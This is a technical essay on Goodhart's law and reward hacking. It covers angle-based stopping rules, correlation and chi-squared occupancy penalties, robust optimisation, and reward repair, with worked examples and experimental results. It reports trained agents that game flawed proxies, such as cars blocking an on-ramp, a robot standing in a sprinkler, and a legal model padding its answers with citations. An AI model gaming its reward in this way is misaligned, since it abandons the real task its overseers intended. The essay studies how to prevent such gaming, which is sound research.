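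In the two-state environment with a bonus of $b=4$ for leaving A, the projected proxy is $(-1.8,\, 1.1,\, 0.3,\, 0.4)$, with length 2.17. Suppose training starts from the uniformly random policy. The A-stay entry is the first to fall to zero. At that point the agent always leaves A, and when in B it stays about 47% of the time. The path can then move only along the edge between settling in B and cycling, and it moves towards cycling because cycling has the higher proxy return.

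| Point on the path | Occupancy measure | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random policy | (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| First boundary | (0, 1.21, 0.375, 0.42) | 0.375 | 5.21 |
| Cycle for ever | (0, 1.33, 0, 0.67) | 0 | 5.33 |

The slide adds only 0.12 to the proxy return but removes all of the true return.

Optimisers that never quite reach the boundary can produce the same pattern. A Boltzmann-rational agent, for example, makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Staying in A once lowers the proxy return by 2.67, while staying in B once lowers it by only 0.33. As the agent's reliability $\beta$ gradually increases, it therefore stops staying in A first, which raises its true return, and later stops staying in B, which lowers it. The true return climbs from 0.25 to about 0.32 near $\beta = 0.7$, then falls towards zero.

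Karwowski and colleagues also prove that steepest ascent never gains more proxy reward per unit of distance on a later stretch than on an earlier one. If it did, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would gain more per unit than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it. The path therefore bends further and further from the direction of the proxy, so they expect drops in true reward to become more likely as training continues.

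Whether a bend is harmful depends on which way the path turns. At $b=4$, the slide and the true reward lie on opposite sides of the projected proxy, at 83 and 80.5 degrees from it, so the slide runs almost directly against the true reward. At $b=2$, the path meets the same edge at a similar angle but turns towards settling in B, and the true return rises from 0.25 to 0.625 at the boundary and then to 1.

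For any bonus between 3 and 7, the true return rises and then falls to zero. Above 7, the projected angle exceeds 90 degrees and the true return falls from the first step. A penalty can also cause a drop, even at a much smaller angle. At $b=-1.1$, the angle to the true reward is only 31 degrees. The true return rises from 0.25 to 0.58 at the first boundary, then falls to 0 as the path moves towards staying in A for ever. This drop is larger than the one at $b=4$, so a small angle doesn't usefully limit the size of a particular drop, although smaller angles make drops less likely in general.

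### A rule for stopping

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell whether a turn helps or hurts, but can tell whether the next step might hurt if they know that the projected angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most $\theta$. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the next step and the projected proxy $\bar R_1$. If the true reward tilts away from the step, it can be as far as $\alpha + \theta$ from the step's direction. The step therefore lowers the return of some possible true reward exactly when $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\alpha < \sin\theta$.

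The designer can measure $\alpha$ from the proxy alone, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is $\|\bar R_1\|\cos\alpha$. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin\theta\, \|\bar R_1\|.$$

Every step that the rule allows raises or preserves the return under every reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, so the true return cannot fall. (The theorem behind the rule covers angles up to 180 degrees as printed, but it holds only up to 90, because $\sin\theta$ falls again beyond that. The pseudocode that Karwowski and colleagues published also has the inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the method should follow the formula.)

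At $b=4$ the threshold is $\sin 80.5° \times 2.17 = 2.14$. The first stretch gains 2.17 per unit, which is above the threshold, but the slide would gain only 0.27 per unit, so training stops at the boundary with a true return of 0.375. Stopping there avoids the drop, but the best possible true return is 1. The bound on $\theta$ doesn't have to be tight here, since any value between about 7 and 90 degrees would stop training at the same point.

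At $b=2$, the slide again gains 0.27 per unit, which is below the threshold of 1.07, so the rule stops training at a true return of 0.625, when continuing would have reached 1. The rule has to stop training here because a designer who knows only the angle can't rule out the true reward's mirror image on the other side of the proxy, also 61 degrees away. Under that reward, cycling is best and the slide does harm. The same thing happens for every bonus between 1 and 3. For positive bonuses up to 1, the rule lets the agent reach the best policy.

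Commenting on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post, one reader expected the stopping rule to end training too early to be useful. They gave the example of training the game character Mario with a proxy that rewards moving right. At first, moving right also makes him more likely to fall into a pit. If the true reward might be for falling into pits, training has to stop before he learns to jump over the first one. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward rules out true rewards that are so opposed to the proxy, but agreed that how to obtain the bound is a big question.

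The worry is partly justified in large environments. The agent reaches the first boundary when one entry falls to zero, and with 100 states and five actions there are 500 entries. An agent that stops there has given up one action in one state and still takes every other action with positive probability. Another commenter raised the related problem that such random policies are unpredictable and can do badly in individual runs, even though the expected true return never fell during training. Karwowski and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much true return an agent can lose by stopping, but it is weak. At $b=4$ the bound is about 2, while the whole range of true returns is 1.

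The rule may be more useful as a signal to collect more information. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure for this. When training reaches the threshold, the designer consults an expensive source such as human experts, obtains a better proxy with a smaller $\theta$, and continues from the same policy. Suppose that at the boundary for $b=4$ the experts supply a new proxy with a bonus of 0.5, which is 19 degrees from the true reward. The path now turns towards settling in B and gains 0.67 per unit against a threshold of 0.27, so training may continue until the true return is 1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the procedure ends at a policy that is optimal for the true reward if the successive proxies approach that reward. They didn't test the procedure with human judgements, and the guarantee depends on experts who can keep improving the proxy without limit.

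### Maximising the worst case

Early stopping chooses only among policies on the optimiser's path. Karwowski and colleagues also look across the whole polytope for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy. They state this objective in terms of returns, but two rewards with the same projection can differ by shaping, which shifts every policy's return by the same constant. The worst case is therefore well defined only for gains over a baseline policy, such as the one at which training starts.

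Take the change in occupancy measure from the baseline and split it into a part along the projected proxy and a sideways part of length $s$. The least favourable reward tilts away from the sideways part by the full angle $\theta$. If it has the same length as the projected proxy, the gain under it is

$$\cos\theta \times (\text{proxy gain}) - \sin\theta\, \|\bar R_1\|\, s.$$

Dividing by $\cos\theta$ gives the quantity to maximise when $\theta$ is below 90 degrees:

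$$(\text{proxy gain}) - \tan\theta\, \|\bar R_1\|\, s.$$

Under each candidate for the true reward, the gain is linear in the occupancy measure. The worst-case gain is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, and a search cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. At $b=4$, each unit of sideways movement incurs a penalty of 12.9, while the proxy return rises by at most 2.17 per unit. The best policy is therefore the one at the first boundary, where the stopping rule also ends.

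The two methods don't always agree, although Karwowski and colleagues state that the stopping rule picks the point on the path with the best worst case. One counterexample is a single decision among four actions with proxy rewards 3, 0, −1 and −2, where $\theta$ is 36 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent eliminates the fourth action and then the third, which leaves the first with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2. The rule stops there, with a worst-case gain of 1.64 over choosing at random, because the next step would lower the return under some possible true reward. But that reward isn't the one that had gained least so far, and always taking the first action would raise the worst-case gain to 1.71. The rule still prevents any fall in true return, but it can stop before the worst-case gain reaches its maximum.

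A later method, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), has almost the same form. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $r$ over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, and it maximises the worst case over all rewards with that correlation. The solution again subtracts a sideways term from the proxy gain. With the proxy rescaled to unit variance, the term's coefficient is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which equals $\tan\theta$ when $r = \cos\theta$. The reference policy is the baseline, and each pair counts in proportion to how often that policy visits it. In five simulated environments, the method gave better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy. One weakness is that shaping changes the correlation, so two proxies that rank policies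 identically can lead to different policies.

### How often drops occurred in simulations

To find out how common Goodhart drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated four kinds of environment:

- grid worlds;
- grid worlds with a cliff that the agent can slip off;
- environments with random transition probabilities and up to 512 states;
- trees in which some leaves end the run and others lead back to the root.

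The experiments used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. Each environment had two randomly drawn rewards, with a random share of the entries set to zero. One served as the true reward, and ten proxies lay on the line from it to the other.

They increased the optimisation pressure in two ways. One used Boltzmann-rational agents with rising reliability, and the other gave agents a bonus for acting randomly and gradually reduced it. Both approximate steepest ascent, which Karwowski and colleagues considered infeasible to follow exactly because a polytope can have exponentially many corners. (The flow constraints describe the polytope without listing its corners, so this obstacle is smaller than they suggest.)

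Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a Goodhart drop. The choice between the two methods made little difference. In follow-up experiments, more distant proxies had larger drops and reached their peak earlier, but the projected angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. Drops were slightly larger at higher discount factors. The number of states had no significant effect, which gives some reason to expect drops in larger environments too.

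The 19.3% counts drops of any size, and most were small. It also depends on how the rewards were drawn. In the two-state environment, if the bonus is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, steepest ascent produces a rise followed by a fall 40% of the time. If the bonus is between 0 and 3, it never does. Interpolating between random rewards spreads errors over many states, whereas a designer's mistake is more likely to be systematic, such as a bonus for one action. The experiment shows that Goodhart drops can occur without a specially constructed example, but it doesn't give the probability that a reward written by a person, or learned from human feedback, will cause one.

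The stopping rule removed every drop in these experiments, using the actual angle between the two rewards. But it often gave up a good deal of true return compared with optimising the proxy fully:

| Environment | Average loss from stopping early | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grid worlds, random rewards | 30% | 21% |
| Grid worlds, penalties off a chosen path | 41% | 37% |
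| Cliff | 44% | 43% |

In some runs stopping early was better, by as much as 62%. Among the runs with a drop, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results crosses zero where the drop is about a fifth of the range of true returns, and for smaller drops the rule lost more true return on average than it saved. They recommend the rule where avoiding a drop matters more than good performance, which seems right. Someone who only wants a high expected true return would often have done better to ignore it, at least in environments like these.

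### Proxies that fail outright in some situations

John Wentworth raised the most prominent objection in the forum discussion, arguing that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility everywhere, optimising it gives a result within $2\epsilon$ of the best. In his view, real failures happen because the proxy stops being even roughly right once behaviour changes. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. When Soviet factories were paid by the number of nails, they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Wentworth worried that a method based on a bounded angle assumes away such cases.

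One of the paper's authors replied that the disagreement is about what "close" means. People usually judge a proxy by the situations that current behaviour produces, and the bounty looked good while people were only killing snakes. The projected angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, including those that current behaviour rarely reaches, so many proxies that seem close are far away by this measure. The author concluded that the results are mainly useful for designing methods that let one estimate the distance during training.

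I think this reply succeeds against the charge that the geometry covers only small errors.

The bonus of 4 makes the proxy badly wrong about leaving A, although the proxy is exactly right for the other three state-action pairs. The projected angle is therefore large, and the rule stops training in time.

The remaining difficulty is finding $\theta$, because the guarantee is only as good as the evidence about situations the agent has not yet reached. An estimate from the current policy's data can be far too small for the reason Wentworth gave, which is that the data contain no snake farms. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the true angle exceeds the assumed bound, the rule may in the worst case permit as large a drop as unrestricted optimisation. In the two-state environment with $b=4$, a designer who believed the angle to be below 7 degrees would let training run all the way to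 cycling.

### Evidence from language models

A commenter who had worked on the power-seeking theorems doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. If it doesn't, the argument about boundaries may not explain over-optimisation in language models. Several recent papers study this over-optimisation directly, but none tests the stopping rule.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewards surface features, including citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Because the true reward never rose, this isn't a Goodhart drop, although the paper calls it the signature of Goodhart's law. Training moved the policy roughly at right angles to the true reward throughout. Stopping early would have saved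 computation but wouldn't have produced a better model.

Waiting for the proxy to plateau isn't a safe substitute for a bound on the angle. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward can start to fall before the proxy stops improving, and recommends using separate, protected evidence about quality to decide when to stop. In the table for $b=4$, the proxy return rises by just over 2% during the slide, so a designer who waited for it to level off would probably stop too late.

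Someone who can occasionally measure the true return might stop optimising as soon as it falls, which works if there is only one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under general conditions on how behaviour changes with optimisation pressure, the true reward has at most one turning point between no pressure and full pressure. Steepest ascent can produce more than one. In the earlier decision among four actions, let the true rewards be 0, −1, 1 and −2. The average true reward then rises from −0.5 to −0.125, falls to −0.2, and finally rises to 0. Stopping at the first fall would miss the best policy on this path.

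Another approach is to ask how much optimisation the data behind a proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure optimisation by the KL divergence $K$ between the trained model and the original one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. The greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

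$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

$K$ should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about any others, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about a quarter.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The theory behind it is less realistic than this fit might suggest, because a real reward model generalises from the responses in its data to similar ones. The formula also sets a limit on the gain but does not predict a fall. In the construction that comes close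 to the limit, optimising beyond the useful amount leaves the guaranteed gain unchanged.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a fall in true reward in a related model. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than an agent with no information. But under a condition on the environment, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that gives better results than the present level if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law shows that a useful amount of optimisation exists, but a designer still needs a way to recognise it during training.

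## Limiting how far a policy moves from the states where the proxy was checked

The projected angle is hard to bound because it depends on the proxy's value for every state-action pair, including pairs that no agent has visited. It is easier to check the proxy on the behaviour of an existing policy and then keep the trained policy close to that behaviour. This approach requires a different measure of closeness between rewards, which weights each pair by how often the existing policy visits it.

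### The objection to equal weights

In the forum discussion of the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader objected that the angle between two rewards could be tiny because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, even though they disagree on the few states an agent is likely to see. The reader argued that closeness between rewards has to mean similar expected returns under the distribution of states that will actually occur.

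One of the authors replied that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics and encode "something about generalization". Realistic policies visit only a small share of all state-action pairs, so a small angle under equal weights requires the rewards to be similar on most of the pairs those policies miss. The author also conceded that a uniform distribution is probably far from any that people would see in practice.

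The defence is right that the stopping rule measures both the angle and the length of each step with equal weights, and that its guarantee depends on using the same geometry for both. But equal weighting gives results that depend on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer of the two-state environment records A as three interchangeable copies that differ only in some irrelevant detail, the task stays the same, but each action in A has three entries in the reward vector instead of one. The angle between the true reward $R_0$ and the proxy $R_4$, which adds a bonus of 4 for leaving A, then falls from 80.5 to 76 degrees.

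The objection also describes a real failure. In the earlier example with a terminal goal worth 1000, a choice the agent rarely faces largely determined the angle, so a proxy was only 0.13 degrees from the true reward even though its optimal policy was the worst possible under that reward.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Karwowski and colleagues describe a misspecified proxy as correlated with the true objective across some distribution of policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a definition. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Let $\mu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\eta^\pi$ be the occupancy measure rescaled to sum to 1, and let $\mu^{\text{ref}}$ be this distribution for the reference policy. A reward $R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with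 the true reward $R_0$ is $r > 0$ over state-action pairs drawn from $\mu^{\text{ref}}$.

"Correlated Proxies" argues that proxies arise when a designer imagines some range of behaviour and writes a reward that works within it. In the paper's traffic simulation, where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes as long as everyone drives normally. The paper's definition places no limit on the proxy's errors at state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

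The reference policy also provides a threshold for failure. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This test is much less strict than asking whether any change of policy moves the two returns in opposite directions.

The uniformly random policy in the two-state environment has a true return of 0.25. It spends three quarters of its time in A, so the four pairs have weights of $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac18$. With this as the reference policy, the correlations are:

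| Bonus $b$ | Projected angle | Correlation | Correlation after removing shaping | True return at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 31° | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19° | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 37° | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 61° | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 80.5° | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0 |

The two comparisons disagree at $b=4$. The projected angle is acute, so a small step in the direction of the proxy raises the true return, but the correlation is negative, so $R_4$ doesn't count as a proxy. The correlation is no better than the angle at predicting what happens at the proxy's optimum. The penalty of 1.1 leads to hacking despite a correlation of 0.69, while the bonus of 2 leads to the best policy with a correlation of only 0.05.

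Part of the disagreement comes from potential shaping, which changes the correlation without changing the policy ordering. The shaped reward $(0,5,-4,-10)$ ranks all policies exactly as $R_0$ does, but its correlation with $R_0$ is −0.32. Its negative, $(0,-5,4,10)$, ranks them in the opposite order, yet its correlation of 0.32 qualifies it as a proxy.

One remedy is to shape both rewards so that each has the smallest possible variance under the reference policy, and then correlate the results. The fourth column of the table gives this correlation, which is $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ and so is positive for every bonus. At $b=4$ it is 0.24, the cosine of 76 degrees. This is the same angle found with three copies of A, because the uniform policy spends three times as long in A as in B. The remedy requires knowing the transition probabilities and enough about the true reward to shape it too.

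### A lower bound on the true improvement

A correlation measured on the reference policy says little about a policy that behaves very differently. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

It is zero if the two policies visit every pair equally often, and infinite if the new policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits.

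Let $g$ be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Let $g_0$ be the same quantity for the true reward. The theorem is

$$g_0 \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to another one can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder's mean changes by $g - r g_0$, so $g - r g_0$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

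A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor $1/r$, because a lower correlation also makes the penalty larger. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. The multiplier of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.63 at $r=0.9$ and 0.15 at $r=0.3$.

At $b=0.5$, moving from the uniform policy to settling in B gives $\chi^2 = 1.67$. In ordinary returns, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35, and the actual gain is 0.75. For bonuses above about 0.88, the bound isn't positive for any policy, although settling in B is still optimal under the proxy up to $b=3$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

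Removing shaping helps here too, and at $b=1$ the bound then guarantees a gain of at least 0.21 for settling in B. In general, if the reference policy takes every action with positive probability and the correlation after removing shaping is positive, the bound guarantees a positive gain for some small policy change.

The designer can estimate $r$ by having people rate situations that the reference policy already produces, which is much easier than bounding an angle over all possible situations. However, training can then use only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. Suppose the reference policy leaves A with probability 0.1 at each step and never leaves B. Cycling then has an infinite divergence, so the bound rules it out however large the bonus is. Of the remaining policies, settling in B is the best under $R_4$, and it is also the best policy under the true reward. But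 if the reference policy never left A, the same restriction would rule out settling in B.

### Visit frequencies and action probabilities

Developers of language models already penalise a model for departing from a reference model, usually through the KL divergence between the two models' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing visit frequencies instead of action probabilities, and using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

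The first change matters because small differences in action probabilities accumulate over time. Let $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose the reference policy leaves A with probability 0.001 per step and then stays in B. A new policy raises that probability to 0.01. The KL divergence between their action probabilities averages only 0.007 over the new policy's discounted time, but the share of discounted time in B rises from 9% to 50%. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 2. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the same change raises the share in B only from 0.1% to 1%.

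Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, and a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for any penalty that increases with the average divergence between action probabilities and any correlation below 1, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised proxy return but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

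The theorem applies to penalties fixed before the environment is chosen, so it doesn't rule out a penalty adapted to the horizon. Dividing the average of 0.007 by $1-\gamma$ gives the total over the run, 0.71. This total is always an upper bound on the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so penalizing it restricts visit frequencies. But such a penalty doesn't limit the chi-squared divergence, so the correlation bound doesn't follow.

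The second change gives more weight to pairs that the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose the reference policy visits a pair once in 10,000 steps and the new policy visits it once in 10. The pair adds about 0.7 to the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded average speed, and without a penalty the autonomous cars blocked a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made all of them look watered. For a language model, a large reward model served as the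 true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
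| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy alone did great damage in every case. The action penalty prevented most of it, but in the pandemic and glucose environments it improved little, if at all, on the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement for glucose but only about a tenth of it for the pandemic, where good behaviour may lie far from the reference policy. For the language model, each prompt is a state that the model's response can't influence, so the action and occupancy penalties are the same and only the switch to chi-squared makes a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

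The experiments used the true return, which a designer wouldn't have, to choose the best penalty strength, so they show what these penalties can achieve when well tuned. The theorem gives a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, but using it still requires an estimate of $r$.

### Optimising for the worst compatible reward

The robust method of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, calculates the worst case exactly. In the notation used here, the smallest value of $g_0$ that the correlation allows is

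$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

At $b=0.5$ this guarantees a true gain of 0.49 for settling in B, compared with 0.35 from the earlier bound. The two guarantees are positive for the same policies, because both require $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The exact calculation therefore doesn't certify improvement for any additional policies, but it can change which of the certified policies training selects.

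A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This excludes implausible worst cases, and the weights of the worst-case reward can show where a policy is vulnerable. In the traffic environment, the weight on acceleration dominated, while the weight on the distance between cars stayed close to zero. In the pandemic environment, the weights fluctuated throughout training, which makes them harder to interpret.

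Both versions beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case returns, which is unsurprising because they optimise that quantity. A more informative test evaluated fixed policies on 1,000 possible rewards drawn at each of several correlations. The version without features had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. The feature-based version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

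Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. This happened because the network that estimates the ratio of visit frequencies was undertrained, and training it longer reduced these visits. They exclude runs containing such pairs from their worst-case scores and report the frequency of the pairs separately, so the scores alone understate the danger.

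The method also needs a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. If $r$ is set higher than the real correlation, the true reward may not be among the rewards the method protects against.

### Low error on the training data

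A reward model fit to ratings or comparisons usually has a low average error on data like its training data. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this makes it a proxy that correlates well with the true reward under the policy that produced the data. The policy that maximizes this proxy may still be bad.

Suppose the data come from a policy that always leaves A and, when in B, leaves with probability 0.001. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 1.6 for leaving B, where the true reward is 0. Leaving B makes up only 0.05% of the data, so the mean squared error is 0.0013 and the correlation with the true reward is 0.997. But under the learned reward, cycling earns 1.07 and settling in B earns 1, so the policy that is optimal for the learned reward cycles and loses all of the true reward. Staying in A is even worse, because it never occurs in the data and the learned reward could assign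 it any value without adding to the error.

Coverage determines when this can happen. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error on data with distribution $\nu$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learned reward misjudges the rescaled return of any policy by at most

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)^2}{\nu(s,a)}}.$$

The regret of the learned reward's optimal policy is at most the sum of two such errors, one for that policy and one for the truly best policy. A low $\epsilon$ therefore ensures low regret if the data cover both policies well. But errors in the learned reward influence which policy becomes optimal, so the designer needs data that cover every policy training might find.

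If the data come from the uniform policy in the two-state environment, the square root is at most 1.63 for every policy, and the true loss is at most $6.5\epsilon$. With the example's error of 0.036, the true loss would then be at most 0.23. In the example, however, cycling leaves B 667 times as often as the data policy does, and the chi-squared divergence is 222. The occupancy penalty would have ruled out cycling because this divergence is so large.

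Covering state-action pairs evenly becomes harder as environments grow. With 10,000 pairs, at least one makes up no more than 0.01% of any dataset, so an error of 1 there adds at most 0.0001 to the mean squared error. The error is harmless if every policy passes through that pair quickly, but not if some policy can stay there.

The same issue arises when people reuse a learned reward. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that research on reward learning mostly evaluates agents trained alongside the reward. They show that the finished reward can fail when used to train new, randomly initialized policies, both in small tabular environments and in continuous control. A new policy may reach states where nobody collected feedback, so the first agent's good performance isn't enough to validate the reward.

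### Repairing the proxy where it fails

Another response is to collect the missing data in the states that the optimised policy reaches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction that it adds to the reward for each transition. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects human comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction.

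The method can fix a wrong ranking by raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering the reward of the rejected one. It favours lowering, on the assumption that most harmful errors come from rewards that are too high. It also discourages corrections to runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly, and gradually relaxes both preferences so that it can still learn if the assumption is wrong.

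Suppose training on $R_4$ produces cycling, and people compare it with a reference run that settles in B. They prefer settling, although it earns 5 under the proxy and cycling earns 5.33. A penalty of 0.6 for leaving B lowers the return from cycling to 4.93 and leaves the return from settling at 5. The new reward is still 72 degrees from the true one, but its optimal policy is now correct. One comparison was enough because it concerned the behaviour that the optimiser had exploited.

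The method also guarantees that if a round of repair leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The guarantee requires people to compare all the relevant runs without error and to judge them by how much each action falls short of the best available one. The experiments instead simulated noisy judgements based on total return, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

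In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, the repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. After two updates, the method outperformed every alternative except in traffic, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. It also beat the best penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues' work and did well even with a randomly initialised reference policy. This makes sense because the reference policy only supplies runs for comparison, and the trained policy doesn't have to stay close to it.

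The repaired rewards could also train new policies from different random seeds, which is in effect the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. But in the glucose environment, performance eventually deteriorated when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repairs. A repair covers the exploits found in earlier rounds, and more optimisation can lead to others.

### Why distance alone is not enough

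*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives a simpler bound that applies to retraining a model, revising its prompt, or selecting among its outputs. Let $d$ be the average KL divergence between the new and original output distributions. If the proxy's error always lies in an interval of width $M$, then moving from the original system to the new one changes the average error by at most

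$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can move between outputs at a given KL divergence. With $M=1$, a divergence of 0.02 allows the average error to change by up to 0.1, and a divergence of 2 allows a change of up to 1, which is no restriction. For an agent that acts over many steps, the whole run has to count as one output. Unlike the correlation bound, this one requires a limit on the proxy's error everywhere, including on outputs the original system almost never produces.

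The bound limits how much the error can grow with distance, but moving a policy further doesn't necessarily increase the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs. All three have a true value of 0, but the proxy gives the second a value of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a divergence of 0.28 but reduces the proxy's average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27 produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the overestimate to 0.4.

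A second example has five outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 at the start. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Its correlation with the true reward under the original distribution is 0.93, and choosing the highest-scoring of several samples at first raises the true reward to 0.68. With thousands of samples, the choice is almost always the worse of the two overrated outputs, and the true reward drops to about 0.1. Limiting the distance from the original distribution would prevent this failure. The other proxy overrates the most common output, whose true reward is 0. Even a restricted adjustment that mostly makes this output more common lowers the true reward to 0.04. No useful limit on distance protects against an error in what the system already does most often, but this error can be detected before any training from the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which is −0.43.

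## Working with large state spaces

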